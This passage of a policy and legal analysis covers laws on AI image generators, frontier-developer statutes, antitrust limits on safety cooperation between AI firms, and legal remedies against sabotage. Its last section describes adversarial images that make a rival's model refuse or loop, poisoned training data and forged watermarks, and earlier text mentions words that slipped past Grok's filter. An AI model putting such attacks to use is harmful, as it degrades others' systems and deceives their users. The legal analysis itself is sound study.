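The British government announced in December 2025 that it would outlaw tools designed to undress people in images. In January, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the ban would be part of the Crime and Policing Bill. Separately, making such an image without consent became a crime in early 2026. The ban on tools would be easier to enforce than the EU's ban because prosecutors wouldn't have to argue about the quality of a filter. But it would miss general editors such as Grok's, where much of the recent abuse took place.

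Minnesota passed its own ban in 2026. The bill, as introduced the year before, would have allowed penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. xAI sued in July to block the law on free-speech grounds. Masnick (2026), a critic of both Grok and the ban, argues that the company has a good case because the state drafted the law far too broadly.

The lawsuit shows a weakness of common rules, since a court could strike down a badly written ban for every company at once, including those that had already paid for better filters. EU lawmakers tried to protect their ban by limiting it to realistic images and allowing pictures made with the consent of the person shown.

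It is too early to say whether any of these bans has changed a product. xAI tightened Grok's filter in January 2026, months before the EU adopted its ban. Public anger and investigations under older laws contributed to that change, and the prospect of new laws may have too.

### Laws on large frontier developers

Three American states have passed laws for companies that train the most powerful general models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents within 15 days. Each violation can cost them up to $1 million.

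New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and a first violation can cost $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

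RAISE's main duties can apply to a technology firm with revenue of $60 billion but not to a startup with revenue of $60 million, even if both sell an app that edits photographs of real people. The case for exempting small companies is that they may have no lawyers or safety staff to spare, and that more competitors give customers more choice. The catastrophes these laws address, such as a biological attack, also seem most likely to involve models that only rich companies can afford to train.

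The last argument fails for image tools. A sexual deepfake harms the woman in it just as much if it came from a company with five employees. Small companies may be more dangerous, since a specialised undressing app needs little money or computing power. The EU's ban accordingly applies to companies of any size.

Lowering the revenue threshold wouldn't solve the problem, though, because the frontier laws don't address this kind of harm. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, in the middle of the Grok scandal, and xAI almost certainly met both of the law's thresholds. But millions of sexualised pictures don't meet its definition of a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

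SB 53 also sets no common level of safety. Each developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A company could include a marginal-risk clause, use it to relax safeguards when a rival does so, and still obey the law. The law does add a penalty for breaking published promises. Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025, but it had had a voluntary safety policy for two years, so the document alone is weak evidence that the law made its models safer.

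A law on media generators could set its threshold by number of users, which is more closely tied to the harm. California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users to mark their output and offer a free detector. Lawmakers moved its start to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's marking duty began. A user threshold would cover a popular startup regardless of its revenue. It would also exempt an undressing app with 50,000 users, so it suits a watermarking requirement better than a ban.

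### Compliance costs and company size

Much of the cost of a safety rule is fixed. Suppose a provider must spend €400,000 a year on two kinds of marks, a detector, and the paperwork. That is 10 percent of revenue for a startup that earns €4 million, and 0.01 percent for a company that earns €4 billion. If the startup makes 5 million pictures a year, the rule adds 8 cents to the cost of each one. The same cost spread over OpenAI's four billion pictures a week would be about 0.0002 cents per picture.

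The startup in this example may have to raise its prices or leave the market, even though both companies follow the same rule. Salop and Scheffman's account of raising rivals' costs suggests that large firms might welcome this. Real figures for the cost of marking are scarce. 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, gives an estimate of €29,300 a year for each AI system, which closely matches a figure from a 2021 study for the European Commission. The estimate appears to concern systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring software, so it is a poor guide to the cost of watermarking video.

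The EU's code reduces the burden on small companies without exempting them. They can join a shared detector run by several signatories instead of building their own. If its detector is expensive to run, a provider with fewer than a million monthly users can charge a reasonable fee to people who send unusually many requests. Journalists, independent researchers and the authorities still get unlimited free access. In July, about half of the code's roughly 190 signatories were small or recent companies.

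When a safeguard protects people who don't use the product, giving startups access to shared tools is better than exempting them from the rule. If a startup can license a good watermarking tool for €20,000 a year, it can compete without leaving its images unmarked. But it might have to license the tool from Google, and would then depend on a competitor's permission to comply with the law.

### Comparing products before and after a law

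The Maastricht audit's figure of 38 percent is a baseline for measuring the effect of Article 50. A complete comparison isn't possible yet, because the duty has covered older systems only since 2 December 2026. If a repeat of the audit in 2027 found marks on 70 percent, the law might be responsible, but watermarking tools have also become cheaper, and some companies might have added marks because of China's rules or pressure from business customers.

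The EU's grace period offers a better test. Between August and December, the marking duty covered new generators but not older ones, although both had access to the same technology. If, say, 75 percent of new generators but only 45 percent of older ones marked their pictures in October, the law would be a likely cause of the difference. Researchers could still make this comparison using original files that people saved in the autumn. They would have to account for the possibility that newer products are better in general, and for some companies having added marks to old products before the deadline.

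Comparing European users with American users would be less informative, because many providers will find it simpler to mark every picture than to maintain two versions. An effective European law could therefore produce no difference between the two regions.

Testers could check whether undressing bans work by sending the same requests to the same products before and after a law takes effect, using photographs of consenting adults. AI Forensics' two samples of Grok's images allowed a similar comparison of the periods before and after xAI introduced its own restrictions.

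Better filters also don't guarantee fewer victims, because some people will move to open-weight models. Researchers could check whether the number of victims falls by repeating the ten-country survey of deepfake victims. They would need to ask about the past year, because a person who became a victim in 2024 would still answer yes in 2028 if asked whether it had ever happened, however well the law worked.

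## Competition law and safety agreements between rivals

Companies in the filter game could also agree with each other to keep their filters, without a new law. Each would earn 10 instead of 9, and outsiders would suffer less harm. But competition law (called antitrust law in the US) is largely meant to stop rivals from making agreements that leave customers with less. Much like a cartel, an agreement to keep filters would withdraw a product that some customers want and raise both companies' profits.

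Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even a small chance of an antitrust case may discourage AI laboratories from cooperating on safety. Felstead considers cooperation such as testing one another's models, sharing incident reports, and pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. The paper is about catastrophic risks from general models, but makers of media generators could cooperate in most of the same ways.

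### How the law sorts agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law from 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se". If rivals agree to fix prices, divide up customers or simply produce less, they lose the case once someone proves the agreement, whatever their reasons were.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. They still lose if a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

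Under US antitrust law, avoiding danger doesn't count as helping competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Two video companies would therefore have a better defence if they argued that a shared filter made customers trust their products than if they argued that it stopped a dangerous race.

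The European Union makes a similar distinction under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Some agreements restrict competition "by object", meaning they are harmful by nature, and others only "by effect". The article lists agreements that limit production or technical development. Unlike an American per se offence, a restriction by object can in theory qualify for an exception. The companies must show that their agreement brings an improvement, gives consumers a fair share of it, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition in place.

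"Consumers" here mainly means the customers in the market concerned. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, wider benefits to society count only if the people who benefit largely overlap with those customers. Deepfake victims are usually not customers in that market, so an agreement to keep a deepfake filter is harder to defend.

### Three agreements

#### Sharing reports of misuse

Suppose five companies with image generators warn each other whenever users discover a word, such as "floss" in the Grok case, that gets sexual pictures past a filter, and each company then decides how to respond. This would probably be legal in both the United States and the EU, because no company has agreed to sell less or charge more, and every company's filter improves. StopNCII, a British service, already lets victims send digital fingerprints of intimate pictures to participating platforms, which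 can then block copies.

Sharing a safety report with rivals creates legal risk if it includes commercial information, such as next month's prices or launch dates, that could help the companies coordinate their sales. Jointly deciding which customers to ban is also risky, since courts may treat that as a boycott. It is safer for companies to share the evidence and make their own decisions.

#### Agreeing on a common watermark

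Technical standards often help competition because they let products from different companies work together. The EU's marking code, for example, requires this of watermark detectors. American courts usually judge standards by the rule of reason. The European Commission's guidelines treat them as normally harmless if anyone can take part, the process is transparent, companies are free to ignore the standard, and the technology is available on fair terms.

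Companies can use a safety standard to exclude a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires. Companies that made steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the steel companies could be liable. Large AI providers would risk a similar case if they chose a watermark mainly because makers of open-weight models could not use it.

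A common standard must not stop companies from exceeding it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. Providers that agreed not to use a watermark stronger than the common one would be restricting competition in much the same way.

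#### Agreeing to delay a video model

Suppose three companies agree not to release, before June, any video generator that accepts photographs of real people. Customers could otherwise have had such a product in March. This is close to a plain agreement to limit output, which American courts can condemn without weighing its effects, and it limits technical development in the sense of Article 101. The companies might defend it as part of a joint testing project, but they would have to explain why the project required all three to wait.

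Rivals could get much of the same protection by agreeing on a test instead of a launch date. For example, a generator might have to block 990 of 1,000 agreed requests for sexual images before release. A company that passed in March could launch then, while one that needed until July would have to wait. Companies would still benefit from working quickly, but only once their filters worked. This agreement is easier to defend as a quality standard, especially if companies may launch without passing as long as they tell customers. But that option would also weaken the protection, because a company afraid of losing users could use it to skip the test.

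### The dispute over a waiver

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (September 2026), calls for the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that safety work can keep up. The plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and doing so requires no agreement with a rival. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

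Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Amodei asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

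Before the essay appeared, senators had already secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in that year's defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The exemption had not become law when the companies began to discuss a slowdown in public.

#### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They ask for an order against the agreement and for triple damages, which American antitrust law allows.

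If slower progress made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less, 10 million subscribers would lose $120 million in a year, and the companies would owe three times that, $360 million, in damages.

Stan reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptance. It uses the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The complaint doesn't claim that their safety concerns are fake.

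The plaintiffs object only to a joint decision to slow down, not to each company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for rules. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs' complaint dates the coordination back to July, when senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The employees meant the statement as a reason for government action, but the plaintiffs present it as an early sign of collusion.

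The case is less than three months old, and such cases often take years. To get past the first stage, the plaintiffs need facts that make an actual agreement plausible, since companies may lawfully say similar things or copy one another. A company can also welcome a proposal without promising to follow it. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more, but joint work on safety could mean sharing test results rather than delaying products.

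The plaintiffs would also have to show that customers got less. There is little sign of that so far in media generation, since OpenAI and Google both released improved models in November. The suit may still make companies more reluctant to cooperate, even on harmless measures such as sharing lists of words that defeat filters.

#### A safety measure or a way to keep rivals out?

Officials and critics doubted the companies' motives. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration described the exemption bid as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the bid a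 ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the danger of a race to the bottom but noted that Amodei's own company was winning the race.

A market leader gains from a general freeze because nobody can catch up. But it could also be right about the danger, so its market position alone can't show whether it supports a freeze for safety or to protect its lead. The terms of an agreement would be better evidence. A limit that held back the most capable model while others caught up would shrink the leader's advantage, whereas a rule that stopped newcomers from training large models but let existing ones stay on sale would mostly protect incumbents.

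By November, Amodei was proposing legislation that would include speed limits (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Companies obeying limits set by Congress wouldn't need an agreement with each other. They can also generally lobby together for such a law, because American antitrust law protects joint petitions to the government.

#### The Chamber of Commerce's experts

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the launch of new AI capabilities should get special legal protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One warned that industries had long set "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another said competition authorities should not be asked to weigh lost competition against safety, because they are not safety experts and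 courts may not allow it. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing that informal coordination would gradually spread.

The Chamber is the largest business lobby in the United States, and its interests are mixed. It represents companies that sell AI, but also many that buy it and would be hurt by a slowdown. It chose the experts, but it still published one answer calling for regulation of AI before release, an unusual position for a business lobby.

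Several experts recommended letters in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would help with a shared watermark or a misuse hotline, but it doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs, so subscribers could still sue. These letters became more valuable in December 2024, when the department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. For joint research ventures that notify the government, an older law also limits damages to the actual loss and guarantees a judgment under the rule of reason. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

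### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord sets out four layers of control for the most capable models:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
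- A team inside the company checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties or penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. Continued use of those practices is therefore weak evidence that the accord changed anything.

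The content of the agreement carries little antitrust risk, because companies that agree to hire auditors are not agreeing to produce less. The regular meetings need more care, because the president's approval gives the companies no immunity if they use the meetings to coordinate launches. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices, and the Supreme Court held that this was no defence.

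The accord also leaves out most of the companies that make media generators. The table compares the accord's signatories with the November list for the EU's code on marking AI output.

| Makers of media generators | Signed the White House accord | On the list for the EU marking code |
|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI, Meta | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, Black Forest Labs | No | Yes |
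| Midjourney, Runway, ElevenLabs | No | No |
| ByteDance, Kuaishou, Alibaba, MiniMax | No | No |

Of the seven companies in Arena's December video table, only Google and SpaceXAI signed the accord. If the signatories agreed on video safeguards, most of their leading competitors could still take the customers the signatories turned away. Including those competitors would make the agreement more effective but also increase the antitrust risk, because customers would have no other supplier.

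### Keeping the market open

Competition policy can also help new providers enter the market. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), a paper for the Brookings Institution, that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly because training is expensive. They want authorities to prevent a dominant provider from extending its power to the products that other companies build on its model. One way is a duty of non-discrimination, which would require the provider to serve its competitors on the same terms as everyone else.

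A duty to keep supplying customers connected to a competitor would have made it harder for Anthropic to restrict Windsurf's access to Claude because OpenAI might buy Windsurf. For media generators, it would protect resellers like Runway and the filmmakers who use them. But it would need an exception for abuse, or an app that used a rival's image model to undress people in images could argue that the supplier had to keep serving it. The supplier should be able to close that account if it would also close the account of an unconnected app that did the same thing.

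Authorities have also examined the partnerships through which startups get computing power. In January 2025, the FTC published a study of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The agency warned that the deals could make it harder for startups to switch cloud providers and give the cloud companies sensitive information about them. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft did not control the startup. Merger law therefore does not cover many of the ties in this industry, such as Tencent's stake in Kling. Rules on exclusive contracts and on the use of a partner's secrets would cover more of them.

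Governments can reduce this dependence by providing computing power themselves. The EU offers startups time on public supercomputers, and the US government began a pilot programme for researchers in 2024. Public programmes can attach conditions to their support. For example, one could give chip time only to startups whose image generators pass an agreed filter test, which would help them compete without rewarding weaker safeguards.

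#### Do more rivals protect people?

Supporters of open markets expect customers to benefit from choice, since a school that dislikes one provider's filter can switch to another. Some race models instead predict that providers cut safety further when they have more rivals, but most of these models concern a disaster that would ruin every provider.

More competition among providers of media generators can both help and harm safety. Suppose each provider independently has a 10 percent chance of leaving out the filter against sexual images of real people. The chance that at least one provider has no filter is 27 percent with three providers and 65 percent with ten, and someone who wants to make a deepfake needs only one such generator. But more providers also make it likelier that a school looking for an unusually strict generator can find one.

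A larger market serves customers with very different wishes, but the people shown in generated images have no say in which generator someone uses. The argument for keeping the market open is strongest when a common rule sets a minimum level of protection for every provider and leaves rivals to compete on price, quality and stricter protection. Without such a rule, there is a trade-off between keeping the market open and protecting the people shown. Limiting the number of providers would still be a poor way to resolve it, because a few large firms may all have weak filters, and open-weight models would remain available.

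### If a provider sabotaged a rival's model

If a provider posted altered pictures to make a competitor's MLLM refuse harmless questions, the competitor would have to rely on older rules about hacking, unfair competition and interference with business, because no law was written for this conduct. Some of these rules fit it better than others.

#### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, covers anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of information and so intentionally damages a computer without permission, even if they don't break in. "Damage" includes making a system or its information less available, which could include making a chatbot refuse to answer.

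But the attacker only posts the pictures on a website, and unsuspecting users upload them. A court might compare this to leaving infected memory sticks in a car park for office workers to plug in. The attacker would reply that the rival invites people to upload pictures, and that its model processed these like any others. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Ryan Calo and colleagues discuss similar cases, such as an altered road sign that fools a driverless car, and find the law unclear. A company that sues normally must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which could be difficult if few people uploaded the pictures.

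Pictures that make a model write endlessly would be an easier case, because they resemble attacks that flood a website with traffic. EU countries must also make it a crime to seriously hinder a computer system by feeding it data without the right to do so. A flood of such pictures might meet that test, but a few hundred wrongful refusals probably wouldn't.

#### Interference and unfair competition

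A claim for interference with business relations better fits the main harm, the loss of customers. In California, the rival would have to show that the attacker intended to disrupt its relations with customers and succeeded, and that the attacker's method was unlawful for some other reason, because ordinary competition also disrupts rivals' business. That last requirement probably also applies to monthly subscriptions that customers can cancel at any time. The rival could cite fraud or computer misuse to meet it, so doubts about the hacking law would also apply to this claim.

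German law fits better because its unfair-competition act directly prohibits deliberately obstructing competitors. A provider that designed pictures to disable a rival's model and spare its own would struggle to present that as ordinary competition. In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair methods of competition without proving a hacking offence, but competitors can't sue under that rule.

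If the attacker dominates the market, antitrust law may also apply. In *Conwood v. United States Tobacco* (2002), an appeals court upheld damages of $1.05 billion against a snuff maker whose staff had removed and destroyed a smaller rival's display racks in shops. Altered pictures could be a modern equivalent. But the snuff maker had about three quarters of its market, and no video generation provider clearly has such a share. A smaller company could do the same thing without being liable for monopolisation.

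#### Other kinds of sabotage

Poisoned training pictures raise an additional problem because the rival's own software collects them. An artist who alters pictures to deter copying can argue that nobody had to take them. That argument would be weaker for a provider that put poisoned pictures on the web for a competitor to collect, but the victim would need evidence of intent, such as internal messages.

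A forged watermark is easier to classify than rigged votes. American trademark law prohibits false statements about the origin of goods in commerce, and a forged watermark attributes a picture to the wrong company's generator. An FTC rule has banned fake consumer reviews since October 2024, but an anonymous choice between two clips may not be a review. A provider that rigged a ranking and then advertised its position would have a weaker defense, since the advertisement itself would mislead customers.

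A provider that spoils its own answers to stop distillation has a better defence than any of these attackers. The company copying its model has usually broken the terms of service, and would have to admit this in court to complain about the answers. But an ordinary customer whom the provider mistakes for a copier has paid for genuine answers and, if they found out, could sue for breach of contract or deception.
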